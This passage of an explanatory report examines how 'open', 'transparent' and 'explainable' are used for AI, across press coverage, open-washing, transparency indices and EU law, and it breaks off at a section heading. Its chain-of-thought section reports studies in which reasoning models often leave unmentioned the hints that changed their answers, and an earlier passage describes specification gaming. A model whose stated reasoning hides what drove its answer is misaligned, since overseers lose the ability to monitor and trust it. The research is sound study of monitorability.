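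### Openness in the newspapers

Few newspaper readers will ever check a licence, so much depends on how journalists use the word. Paris and colleagues analysed 223 articles that discussed open AI between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 104 came from four US newspapers, 65 from *Le Monde* and 54 from *China Daily*. "Open source" appeared in 146 of the English-language articles and "open weight" in only four. (They give the number of English-language articles as 156, although their counts for the individual newspapers add up to 158.)

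The articles contained 92 definitions of openness. Journalists applied the word to source code in 35 of them, while six mentioned weights and four mentioned data. Another 40 didn't specify any part of the system. Journalists wrote about modifying a system in 40 definitions and about studying or inspecting it in 10. About half the definitions included "freely" or "for free", which can refer to price or permissions.

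Some articles wrongly called AI systems open source. One described the DeepSeek app as "completely open-source", but the app is proprietary, and DeepSeek had published only the model's weights, the code for running it and a research article. Two articles from 2023 called Meta's first LLaMA model open source, but Meta had given the weights only to academics it approved case by case. When someone leaked the weights, Meta filed requests to remove the copies.

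Another article contrasted OpenAI, which keeps its training data secret, with rivals whose open source models let researchers scrutinise theirs. Very few of the models that newspapers call open source allow this. A reader would conclude that outsiders can inspect an open model's training data, and might then wrongly assume that Llama or DeepSeek is transparent in this way.

The coverage was also more favourable than critical. About 66% of the articles mentioned a benefit to society and 32% mentioned a risk. *China Daily* was consistently positive, while the other newspapers, apart from *USA Today*, gave more space to the risks. When journalists reported the claim that openness makes AI safer, they presented it as somebody's opinion 87% of the time.

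The study is good evidence of what these six newspapers printed, but not of what readers understood. One researcher did the initial coding, and *China Daily*'s English edition may differ from the newspapers that Chinese readers see. The vocabulary has also changed since March 2025. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) observes a shift from "open source" to "open weight" and concludes that the OSI's definition "did not gain support".

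The better term, "open-weight", hasn't ended the confusion with "open-source". Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) correctly explains that users can download, customise and run open-weight models on their own systems, but soon afterwards quotes a prediction that "open-source models" will handle most business queries. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the Stanford computer scientist James Landay complains that people keep mixing up the two terms.

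### Open-washing

Critics accuse developers of open-washing when they take credit for openness but withhold things the critics expect an open system to include. In a well-known case, Meta called Llama 2 open source when it released the model in 2023. It published the weights but kept the training data and training code private, and its licence restricts some uses. Stefano Maffulli of the OSI objected that year, saying the licence was not open source. OSI volunteers later tested Llama 2 against the new definition, and it failed. OpenUK notes that the mainstream press picked up the accusation of open-washing.

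Meta has publicly justified its releases by citing their benefits. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented open source AI as good for innovation and security and compatible with making a profit. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of the risks. As Nobel and colleagues report them, these statements give reasons for releasing a model or holding it back, but they don't address Maffulli's narrower complaint about the licence.

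Safety is a serious reason to withhold a model's weights, because once they are public, the developer can't recall them, see what people do with them, or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. It could also justify a licence that forbids some uses, though criminals are unlikely to obey it. But safety does much less to explain why Meta, which published its weights, kept the training data private. Legal risk is a more likely explanation. The OSI points out that laws that allow a developer to train on data often limit passing that data on.

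Nobel and colleagues describe Meta's commercial reasons for releasing Llama. Outside developers build tools for a free model, which helps make its design an industry standard. A free model also puts pressure on rivals that charge for access, such as OpenAI, and makes Meta more attractive to researchers who want to talk about their work. Meta can get these benefits by publishing the weights while keeping the data private. Calling Llama "open source" brings further advantages, including a good reputation and lighter duties under European law.

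A company with a commercial motive for calling its model open may still be using the label correctly, and a false label may be an honest mistake. White and colleagues attribute some of the mislabelling to confusion, because many developers don't realise that open source licences were written for software and fit model weights badly. They cite a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence. Others were modified versions of restricted models, released under an open licence by people who had no right to do so. A hobbyist who does this is probably careless, but a company with Meta's legal department has less excuse.

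Whether a release counts as open-washing also depends on what people expected. Kalra (2025), in *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains*, applies the term to models that have open licences but whose developers keep the training data or code private. DeepSeek R1 could count as open-washing by that standard. Yet R1 could also fall into Class III of the Model Openness Framework, named "Open Model", so DeepSeek could call it open in good faith and still be accused of open-washing under Kalra's definition.

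Kalra also finds that expectations differ between fields. Researchers want enough material to reproduce a result, while musicians and artists care more about attribution and whether a developer used their work fairly. In finance and healthcare, Kalra says, openness can mean thorough internal records that a regulator can audit, even if the organisation publishes nothing. In the terms used here, that is closer to transparency towards the regulator, since outsiders can't obtain or change the system. A hospital could call such a system open in good faith, but a researcher who asked for the weights would feel misled.

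Developers can avoid much of this by naming the part they have released. "Open weight" refers only to a model's weights, so nobody who knows the term should expect training data from Moonshot. A large hosting company may still dislike K3's licence, but it would struggle to accuse Moonshot of passing the model off as open source.

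## What do people mean when they call an AI system transparent or explainable?

A claim that a model is transparent is even harder to check than a claim that it is open, because it usually leaves out what people can see and who can see it. For example, the supplier of a diagnostic tool may give a hospital the tool's full test results while patients don't know the tool exists. If the supplier called the tool transparent, patients could reasonably disagree.

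### Transparent about what, to whom and for what purpose?

Philosophers of technology have proposed a definition that fills these gaps. A thing X is transparent to an audience A for a purpose P if relevant and understandable information about X is available and accessible to A, and sufficient for P. This adds a purpose to the working definition used here. They call it moral transparency when the purpose is to judge whether X supports or conflicts with values such as fairness and privacy.

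Each condition can fail separately. If the supplier never tested the tool on people over 80, information about its accuracy for them isn't available to anyone. If the supplier ran the test but won't share the results, or buries them in a footnote, the information is available but not accessible. A table of error rates may be accessible, but a patient may not understand it. A clear account of how much electricity the tool uses is irrelevant to a patient who wants to know whether to trust a diagnosis.

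The purpose also limits how much anyone has to disclose. A confidential inspection by an auditor with real powers may be enough to check a tool for discrimination. The definition doesn't always require explainability either, since a hospital might show through testing that a tool is safe even though nobody can say how it works.

On this account, transparency is a state of affairs, while openness is a willingness to be forthright. Edward Snowden's leaks made the US National Security Agency's surveillance more transparent, even though the agency itself was not being open. This sense of "openness" is separate from whether a model's weights can be downloaded.

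The definition also allows X to be something other than the model. Transparency *of* a tool covers things like its code, training data and accuracy, while transparency *concerning* it includes facts about the organisation around it, such as why the hospital bought the tool, whether doctors follow its advice, and how a patient can complain. A hospital could publish every model weight without disclosing that its doctors ignore the tool. *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency* makes a related distinction between "functional" transparency, about a system's inner workings, and "outward" transparency, about its relationship with developers, users and the media. Outward transparency may be straightforward to achieve even when the model is a black box, so the model's opacity is not a good reason to withhold it.

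Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, also want to look beyond the model. They prefer "AI transparency" to "algorithmic transparency", and point to a report on the latter that listed seven matters to address, only one of which was the algorithm. They add six considerations to the usual work on explaining models:

- who owns the code and data, and what counts as a trade secret
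- whether people could abuse the information, for example to game the system
- how well ordinary users understand data and algorithms
- the words and metaphors that translate mathematics into everyday language
- markets in personal data, which obscure where the data came from
- personalised results, which make it hard for a regulator to spot a pattern of discrimination

Most of these are obstacles to transparency or reasons to limit it, rather than facts to disclose, so Larsson and Heintz treat transparency as a balance between competing interests. They are also wary of the word's appeal. People commonly speak of understanding as seeing, so "transparency" sounds good before anyone has specified what there is to see. Larsson and Heintz cite Crain, who argued in a 2018 study of US data brokers that transparency can at worst create "an illusion of reform".

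Amsterdam's public register of algorithms shows how a well-meant disclosure can leave out important information. In April 2024, it had an entry for a system that estimated the risk that a home was an illegal holiday rental. The entry listed the type of model, the method for explaining its scores, the toolkit for detecting bias and the training that staff would get. It left out the system's accuracy and whether the explanations helped staff.

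In a value-based approach to transparency from 2024, an organisation lists the values that matter for an AI system, says what it means by each, turns them into measurable requirements, publishes the results, and explains how it dealt with conflicts between values. The results cover what people do as well as what the software does. For a system that detects benefit fraud, they might include how many false accusations staff caught and how many appeals succeeded.

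These accounts conflict in two ways. The value-based approach mainly aims to show the general public that a system is legitimate, so a confidential audit wouldn't satisfy it but could count as transparency under the X, A and P definition. The value-based approach also separates transparency about a whole system from explanations of single outputs, whereas the philosophers' definition treats explanation as contributing to transparency. An organisation can easily manage both differences by naming its audience and purpose.

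The conflict with Larsson and Heintz is harder to settle. If the benefits office publishes exactly how it defines and detects fraud, the public can judge the system better, but people who want to cheat it can use the same information. Someone has to decide whether public scrutiny or preventing fraud matters more.

*The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* identifies three ways values get into a system, some easier to disclose than others. The first is how developers formulate the problem, such as what they count as fraud. The second is which mistakes they would rather risk, such as accusing honest people or missing dishonest ones. Developers can report both choices if they made them knowingly. The third is specification gaming, where a system meets its measured target in a way its developers didn't intend. They can't disclose this until they discover it, so an honest list of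 intended values may be a poor guide to what the system does.

### Can a person follow the model?

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguishes three ways people might understand a model without a separate explanation.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. The bank's two-weight loan formula is easily simulatable, but a weighted sum with 10,000 inputs is not, even though it requires only multiplication and addition. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, is simulatable if it is small but not if it has thousands of branches. Size can therefore matter more than the type of model.

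A model is decomposable if each input, weight and step has a meaning that people can grasp. The long weighted sum might pass this test if every input were familiar, like age or blood pressure. Lipton warns that even familiar parts can mislead. A model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether its inputs also include age and immune status. People who are old or have weak immune systems are at greater risk and may also be more likely to get vaccinated, so a reader who sees a positive weight could wrongly conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

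Lipton's other distinction concerns the learning algorithm. For some simple models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single best solution. They generally can't prove this for deep learning, the method behind modern language models. But such a proof reveals little about what a particular model has learned. A mathematician could know that training will find the best formula for a hospital's data without knowing what the formula is.

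Lipton calls all three "transparency". In this report's terms, the first two are forms of interpretability, and the third is knowledge about how a developer made the model. Lipton's other category, post hoc explanations, includes written reasons, heat maps that highlight parts of an image, similar past cases, and simple approximations of what a model does near a given case.

### Local, global and faithful explanations

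A local explanation covers one output, or the outputs for very similar cases, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves overall. People often want both, but an explanation that is correct locally can be wrong about the model as a whole.

Suppose a model scores the risk of a treatment only by how many years a patient's age is from 40, so patients aged 20 and 60 both score 20. A correct local explanation would be that each extra year adds a point for the older patient but subtracts one for the younger. For a global explanation, someone might fit a single straight line to the scores of patients spread evenly between 20 and 60. That line would be flat, at a score of about 10, which wrongly suggests that age, the model's only input, makes no difference.

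A common way to produce local explanations is to make many slightly altered copies of a case, run the model on each, and fit a simple formula to the results. The formula may be accurate for cases very similar to the original and badly wrong for less similar ones.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what determined the model's output, so a persuasive explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, a model might learn to recognise images from a portable X-ray machine, which staff use for patients too ill to leave their beds, and flag those images as pneumonia, often correctly. A separate program might then explain each flag by highlighting shadows on the lungs. Doctors would find this convincing, since they look for shadows themselves and many of these patients have them. But the explanation would be unfaithful, because the model was responding to the type of machine. The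 model would also flag a patient with healthy lungs if staff used the portable machine.

One way to test for this error is to change what the explanation names. If the model still reports pneumonia after the shadows are removed from the image, the shadows weren't the reason. Asking doctors which explanation they prefer won't catch the error, and could make it worse by rewarding the most medical-sounding reasons.

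### Should developers avoid black boxes?

Cynthia Rudin, the critic of counterfactual loan explanations mentioned earlier, thinks that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can follow directly. She argues that if a post hoc explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would amount to the same model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it usually can't tell whether their case is one of those.

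Rudin argues that simple models are often no less accurate than complex ones when the data is a table of meaningful facts, such as ages and past convictions. The best-known example involves COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin describes a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences that predicts rearrest about as well on data from Florida. A defendant could check this model in a minute and would notice immediately if the court had the wrong number of offences.

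This argument is strong for tables of data, but it is less helpful for systems that write text or hold a conversation, because no known set of simple rules does this as well as a large language model. In those cases, the only alternative to imperfect explanations of a black box may be no explanation at all.

Post hoc explanations can be useful for finding faults even where they are a poor basis for trust. Ganapini (2021), in *Transparency as design publicity*, summarises a paper by Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, who are sceptical of counterfactual explanations because they don't show whether a decision was justified. A refused applicant may learn which change in income would have reversed the decision, but not whether income should matter that much. Loi and colleagues would rather have developers explain a system's goal, how they translated it into mathematics, and how they tested the result.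 Ganapini agrees this is valuable, but would keep post hoc explanations to check for faults.

The 10% error rate matters less for this use because the explanation only has to give an engineer something worth testing. If a heat map suggests that a model's output depends on which X-ray machine was used, the engineer can check by switching machines. A patient who relies on the same heat map to accept a diagnosis has no such test.

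Some post hoc explanations are also easier to verify than others. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual explanation by entering the changed inputs. But even a correct one may reveal very little about how the model works.

### Does a displayed chain of reasoning count?

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. It looks like an ideal explanation because it is in plain language and users can read it without special tools.

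A chain of thought doesn't fit neatly into Lipton's categories. The model produces the text before the answer and uses it as input for what comes next, so it isn't quite a post hoc explanation. But reading the text isn't enough to follow the model, because the calculations that select each word remain obscure and can draw on information that doesn't appear in the text.

Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a hint, such as a note in a multiple-choice question that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the hint makes the model switch from A to B, a faithful account would mention the expert. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that the rate at which reasoning models mentioned hints they had used was often below 20%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites this result among others and calls the evidence of unfaithful reasoning "extensive".

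*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a more encouraging experiment, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although it used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a reader of the reasoning can detect what they need to know. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out a key factor.

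A hint is an artificial influence, so these tests don't show which parts of ordinary reasoning matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this, mainly for maths problems. They cut off a model's reasoning after each step, had the model finish from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change in that share when the step is added:

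importance = share with the step − share without it

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, and the two sentences look equally important on the page. The first made no difference, but after the second the model found a mistake in the position of a point, and the share rose from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues then tested whether other language models could identify the important steps by reading the text. Capable models did better than a simple baseline, but scored well below the best result possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a model specifically for the task helped a lot when the original answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. So the text contains some information about which steps matter, but a reader can't reliably extract it.

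These findings are limited because the experiments used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and mostly maths problems. A step with no measured importance may also still be useful, since the model might have written something equivalent if the researchers had cut it. The measure shows whether a particular step changed the likely outcome, not whether the model could have managed without reasoning at all.

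The difficulty of the problem also seems to matter. Du and colleagues found that nearly every response to the hardest sets of problems had at least one step that clearly changed the outcome, while fewer responses to the easier sets did. They also cite work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model cannot reach the answer without it, and other work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. A chain of thought may therefore be least informative on easy questions, where it looks most orderly.

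A displayed chain of thought provides transparency only about what the model wrote on the way to its answer. It might also explain the answer, but only if the reasons in the text determined that answer, which a user can't establish by reading it. It doesn't make the model interpretable. If a bank used a language model to assess loans, it shouldn't copy the chain of thought into its refusal letters without first testing it, for instance by changing the fact presented as decisive and checking whether the model still refuses.

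### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known attempt to measure transparency in AI, scores companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. It has little to do with explaining a model's answers. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the index since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point.

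| Part of the index | Indicators | Examples of what earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Sources of training data, pay and protections for data workers, energy use, cost of the model |
| Model | 30 | Architecture, downloadable weights, tests of risks, thresholds for unacceptable risk |
| Downstream | 36 | Number of users, incident reports, the system prompt, protection for whistleblowers |

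One downstream indicator is whether users can see a model's "intermediate tokens", which include its chain of thought. A company gets the point for showing this text, even if the text doesn't accurately reflect how the model reached its output. No indicator requires a company to give correct reasons for a particular output, so a company could score 100 without a refused loan applicant ever learning why they were refused.

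Wan and colleagues define transparency as public access to information. Their definition is narrower than the one used here in that the audience is always the public, so a company that shows everything to a regulator in confidence gets little credit. It is also broader, because the audience doesn't have to understand the information, although some of the indicators require useful detail.

The average score was 40.69, down about 17 points from 58 in 2024. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own web page, rounds the new average to 41 and also reports a 17-point fall. The paper's abstract and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* both give 40, which would make the fall 18.

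The 17-point drop from the year before doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed, because the indicators changed too. Wan and colleagues kept only nine unchanged, modified 36 and added 55. They deliberately made some stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained the model to have.

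The companies in the index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined with scores of 26, 32, 14 and 14. Without them, the average would have been about 49. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. The researchers had to gather information on six companies themselves and may have missed things that the companies' own staff would have found.

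Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, including Meta, which fell by 29 points, and Mistral, which fell by 37. IBM's score rose to 95, the highest in the index's history. A company can evidently disclose nearly everything on the list if it wants to, though IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers do.

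The index is also a rare test of whether open models are transparent. Wan and colleagues note that people sometimes use "transparency" and "openness" interchangeably, but they define openness separately, as public access to at least a model's weights. The five developers with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points, against about 35 for the other eight, though IBM's score accounts for much of the difference. The median was 32 among the open developers and 37 among the closed ones. Writer, which keeps its weights private, scored 72, more than twice the score of DeepSeek or Meta.

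Openness is worth so few points that "openness index" would be a poor name for the project. "Transparency" can cover other measurements too. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes the Partnership on AI's own "Transparency Report", which also covers 13 providers but looks at how they document the effects of their models after release. A company could therefore do well in one assessment and badly in the other.

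Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that there is no standardised data for tracking explainability over time. Nobody can therefore say whether AI systems became more or less explainable in the year that their makers' transparency scores fell.

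## Do laws and technical standards settle the meanings?

EU legislators mostly haven't said exactly what they mean by transparency, although they have more reason to than the writers of ethics guidelines, because regulators can fine a company that breaks the law. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* (Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert, 2022) examines ten EU laws that require transparency, in areas from financial markets to working conditions, and none of them defines it. The laws instead require particular actions, such as explaining information to someone, reporting to an authority, storing records or making a document public.

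Kiseleva and colleagues also found that the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act used "transparency" both for enabling the users of a high-risk system to interpret its output and for telling people that they were dealing with a machine. The final Act kept both uses. Its preamble describes transparency broadly enough to include traceability, explainability and telling people about their rights, but a preamble creates no duties, and the Act's long list of definitions omits the word.

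### Four duties in the AI Act

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or pays someone else to, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. If a software company sells a loan-scoring system to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's credit.

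| Provision | Who has the duty | Who receives the information | What they receive | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | Instructions, and a system whose output they can interpret | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 50 | Provider or deployer, depending on the case | People who meet an AI system or its output | A notice, label or hidden mark | Yes |
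| Article 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Authorities, companies that build on the model, and the public | Documentation and a summary of the training content | Yes |
| Article 86 | Deployer of a high-risk system | A person whom a decision harms | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally, but without practical effect |

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Like the philosophers' definition of transparency, this requirement names an audience and a purpose, but the audience doesn't include the public. Deployers don't have to understand how the model produces its output. A bank can interpret a score of 8 if it knows what the score predicts and how often the prediction is wrong, so a black box could meet the requirement.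 "Interpret" in Article 13 therefore means something different from "interpretability" as used in this report.

In Article 50, transparency means disclosing the use of AI, not explaining how a model works. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a chatbot's provider must make sure people know from the start that they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it. A deployer who publishes a deepfake must add a label that people can see or hear, so a mark that only software can detect meets the provider's duty but not the deployer's.

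Some of these disclosures are very thin. A shop that uses AI to read customers' emotions must tell them that the system is operating, but the European Commission says that Article 50 doesn't require the shop to tell them its purpose. (Data protection law separately requires organisations to say why they process personal data.)

A news site that publishes AI-generated text on a matter of public interest has to label it, unless the text has had human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A spell-check doesn't count as review. Readers may never learn that a machine wrote a properly reviewed article, but they know who is responsible if it is wrong. This rule is unusual because transparency normally supports accountability, but here legislators accept a form of accountability in place of transparency.

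Article 53 comes closest to treating openness as transparency. It requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to document their models for the authorities, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act drops the first two duties for a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information. This exception doesn't cover the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

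The preamble justifies the exception on the grounds that such a release ensures high levels of transparency and openness. It also acknowledges that the release may reveal little about the training data, so the provider must still publish the summary. Legislators thus noticed one way in which openness falls short of transparency, but there are others. For example, a company that downloads the weights may still not know which tests the developer ran, and would have to run its own.

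The Act's test for an open release is also easier to pass than the Open Source Initiative's, because it doesn't require the training code. DeepSeek R1 isn't open source AI under the Initiative's definition, but it could qualify under the Act if it doesn't count as posing systemic risk. Kimi K3 probably couldn't, since its licence requires some businesses to ask for permission. Neither developer could use an open licence to avoid Article 50 or the rules for high-risk systems.

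### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), to delay the main rules for high-risk systems, including Article 13. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), employment, education and credit assessment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

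A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A loan-scoring system that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without the instructions that Article 13 requires.

Article 50 applied from its original date, but providers whose systems were already on the market had four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks.

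Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, doesn't postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply yet, so a bank that refuses someone a loan today doesn't have to honour that person's right under Article 86. The European Commission acknowledged in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to EU governments, that Article 86 would have no practical effect during such a delay. The Commission was describing its original proposal, but the final law postpones the same classification rules, so the point still holds.

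### A phone contract for €10 a month

An older law may help that applicant more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what this phrase requires in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

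An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a credit agency's automated assessment. The customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (*Recent ECL*, 2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law by not giving the customer enough information. But the court that had to enforce this finding didn't know what information the agency should provide, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

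The CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how. One suitable way is to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Simply communicating the algorithm is not enough. The German privacy blog datenschutz notizen adds that a detailed description of every step isn't enough either, and that the information must relate to the individual case.

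The CJEU based this on the GDPR's requirements of transparency and intelligibility. An organisation can therefore disclose its entire formula and still fail to be transparent under the GDPR.

The bank's refusal letter would do fairly well under this ruling because it gives the score, the pass mark and two ways to qualify, but it should also state the income of 40 and the debt of 15 that the bank used. An applicant whose true debt is 12 would then see the mistake. If the letter only advised cutting the debt by 2.5 thousand, the same applicant might pay off that amount without realising that they already qualified.

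The words "actually applied" matter for black-box models because a post hoc explanation can be clear without describing the procedure that the bank applied. A court may therefore need evidence that someone has tested whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

Companies often object that an explanation would give away trade secrets. The CJEU held that a company making this objection must show the information to a data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National laws can't impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. The person may get only part of the information while an authority inspects the rest. In Bovens's terms, the authority is a forum that can question the company.

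The GDPR also has its own principle of accountability. An organisation is responsible for following the law's data protection principles and must be able to show that it does. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation, but the principle covers only the handling of personal data. A bank could prove that it complied without having a good reason for setting its pass mark at 10.

The right to information about the logic involved applies only to decisions that a machine makes alone. The law firm Arthur Cox describes the ruling as building on the court's earlier SCHUFA decision, which held that a credit score can itself be such a decision when a lender relies on it heavily. If a loan officer looks at the score but genuinely weighs the whole case, the applicant may have no right to this information under the GDPR.

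The European Commission's *Article 86* should eventually help in those cases, because it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a human is involved. But the applicant gets an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which may be less than the GDPR provides. A bank might be able to comply by saying that the score counted heavily and that the debt was too high, without saying how much debt would have been acceptable. AlgoSoc argues that the right may also have limited practical impact because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

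### "What", "how" and "why"

Technical standards are a better source of definitions, since part of their purpose is to define terms. The best-known definitions in the US come from the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the standards agency NIST published in 2023. It says that transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability how the system made a decision, and interpretability why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

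For the refused loan, the "what" is that the bank's model scored the application 8, using an income of 40 and a debt of 15. The "how" is that the income added 20 points and the debt took away 12. The "why" is that the applicant has too much debt for their income, given the bank's pass mark.

The separation is useful, but less clean than the three question words suggest. With a formula this simple, anyone who knows how the bank calculated the score can also see why it was low. If the bank used a large model instead, an engineer could record every multiplication, which would completely answer "how", and the applicant still wouldn't understand why the score was low.

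ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard for AI vocabulary, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. It notes that this is meant to answer the question "why?", which NIST's framework assigns to interpretability. A supplier whose contract requires "explainability" could therefore follow NIST and deliver an account of the model's mechanism, when the customer was following ISO and expected a list of the main factors.

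ISO/IEC 22989 also has two definitions of transparency. An organisation is transparent if it communicates its activities and decisions to the relevant people in a way they can understand, and a system is transparent if appropriate information about it is available to them. A bank could therefore buy a transparent system without being a transparent organisation. The standard defines accountability as being answerable for actions, decisions and performance. This is looser than Bovens's definition because it doesn't specify a forum to answer to or any consequences.

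Nobody has to use either set of definitions, but a contract that refers to "explainability as defined in ISO/IEC 22989" is much clearer than one that refers only to "explainability".

### One set of instructions

Suppose that in 2028 a software company supplies the bank with its scoring formula and instructions for use. In the instructions, the company gives its contact details and states that the system is for scoring consumer loans. It reports how accurate the system was in tests, and warns that the system does worse for applicants under 25 and that old debt records can lead to wrongful refusals. It explains how to read a score, how to store the system's logs and when to expect updates. It also tells staff to check by hand any application within 2 points of the pass mark.

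If all of this is correct, clear and complete, the company has met its duty to provide instructions under Article 13. The same document does much less for other purposes:

| Duty or aim | Do the instructions meet it? |
|---|---|
| Help the bank use the system and interpret its scores (Article 13) | Yes |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | No, but this duty arises only if the bank adds something like a chatbot |
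| Explain an automated refusal (GDPR) | No, because they contain nothing about the applicant's data |
| Explain the system's role in a refusal (Article 86) | No, because the bank has to explain its own decision |
| Let outsiders obtain or change the system (openness) | No, and Article 13 doesn't require it |

The applicant in the earlier example scored 8, 2 points short, so the bank should have checked the application by hand. The applicant cannot know this, because the company wrote the instructions for the bank. But a regulator who obtained the instructions and the logs could see that the bank had skipped the check. The European Commission notes that anyone who suspects a breach of the high-risk rules can complain to the authorities under Article 85. The instructions could therefore help someone hold the bank to account even if the person who complained learns nothing from them.

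The outcome could be worse if the company supplied a black box. Article 13 requires instructions to describe a system's ability to help explain its output, but only "where applicable". The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* recommends explainability techniques for meeting this and other parts of the article, but the article doesn't prescribe any. A company could arguably comply without offering a tool to explain individual scores. The bank would still owe refused applicants an explanation under the GDPR, so it would have to build its own tool or buy a different system.

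### How much ambiguity is left?

EU law makes the terms less ambiguous within each provision, because each one identifies who must inform whom and roughly what about. But "transparency" still means different things in different provisions, so a manager who hears that a product "meets the AI Act's transparency requirements" has to ask which article the speaker means. This drawback is reasonable because it lets each rule fit its purpose. For example, a bank choosing a scoring system needs a table of error rates, which would not help a caller who wants to know whether a voice is human.

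Kiseleva and colleagues propose to organise these terms by making transparency a broad legal principle, with explainability, record-keeping, documentation and other measures as ways to achieve it. This would help developers who can't fully explain a black box, because they could show in other ways that they had complied. But a bank with excellent records might count them towards transparency and feel less pressure to give applicants reasons. Separate duties, such as the one in the GDPR, would still be necessary to prevent this.

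The law also doesn't specify when a system is "sufficiently transparent" (Article 13) or when an explanation is "clear and meaningful" (Article 86). Technical standards were supposed to supply some of the detail for high-risk systems, but they are late. The European Parliament and Council gave this as one reason for the postponement, and said that timely standards and guidance would reduce the risk of "divergent interpretation".

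The detail for Article 50 comes from documents with less legal force than the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that the code of practice on AI-generated content is voluntary. Companies that sign the code can use it to help demonstrate compliance, but signing isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

Courts will have to settle the remaining disputes, which can take years. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, but the CJEU didn't rule on what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell a consumer until 2025.

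## Do developers, users and policymakers understand the terms alike?

Courts may need years to settle what the legal wording requires, and until then the people who build, use and regulate AI have to rely on their own understanding of it. Surveys suggest that these groups largely agree about transparency, but in interviews people give the term many different meanings, sometimes within one company. The findings differ partly because of how researchers ask.

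### A survey of 400 people

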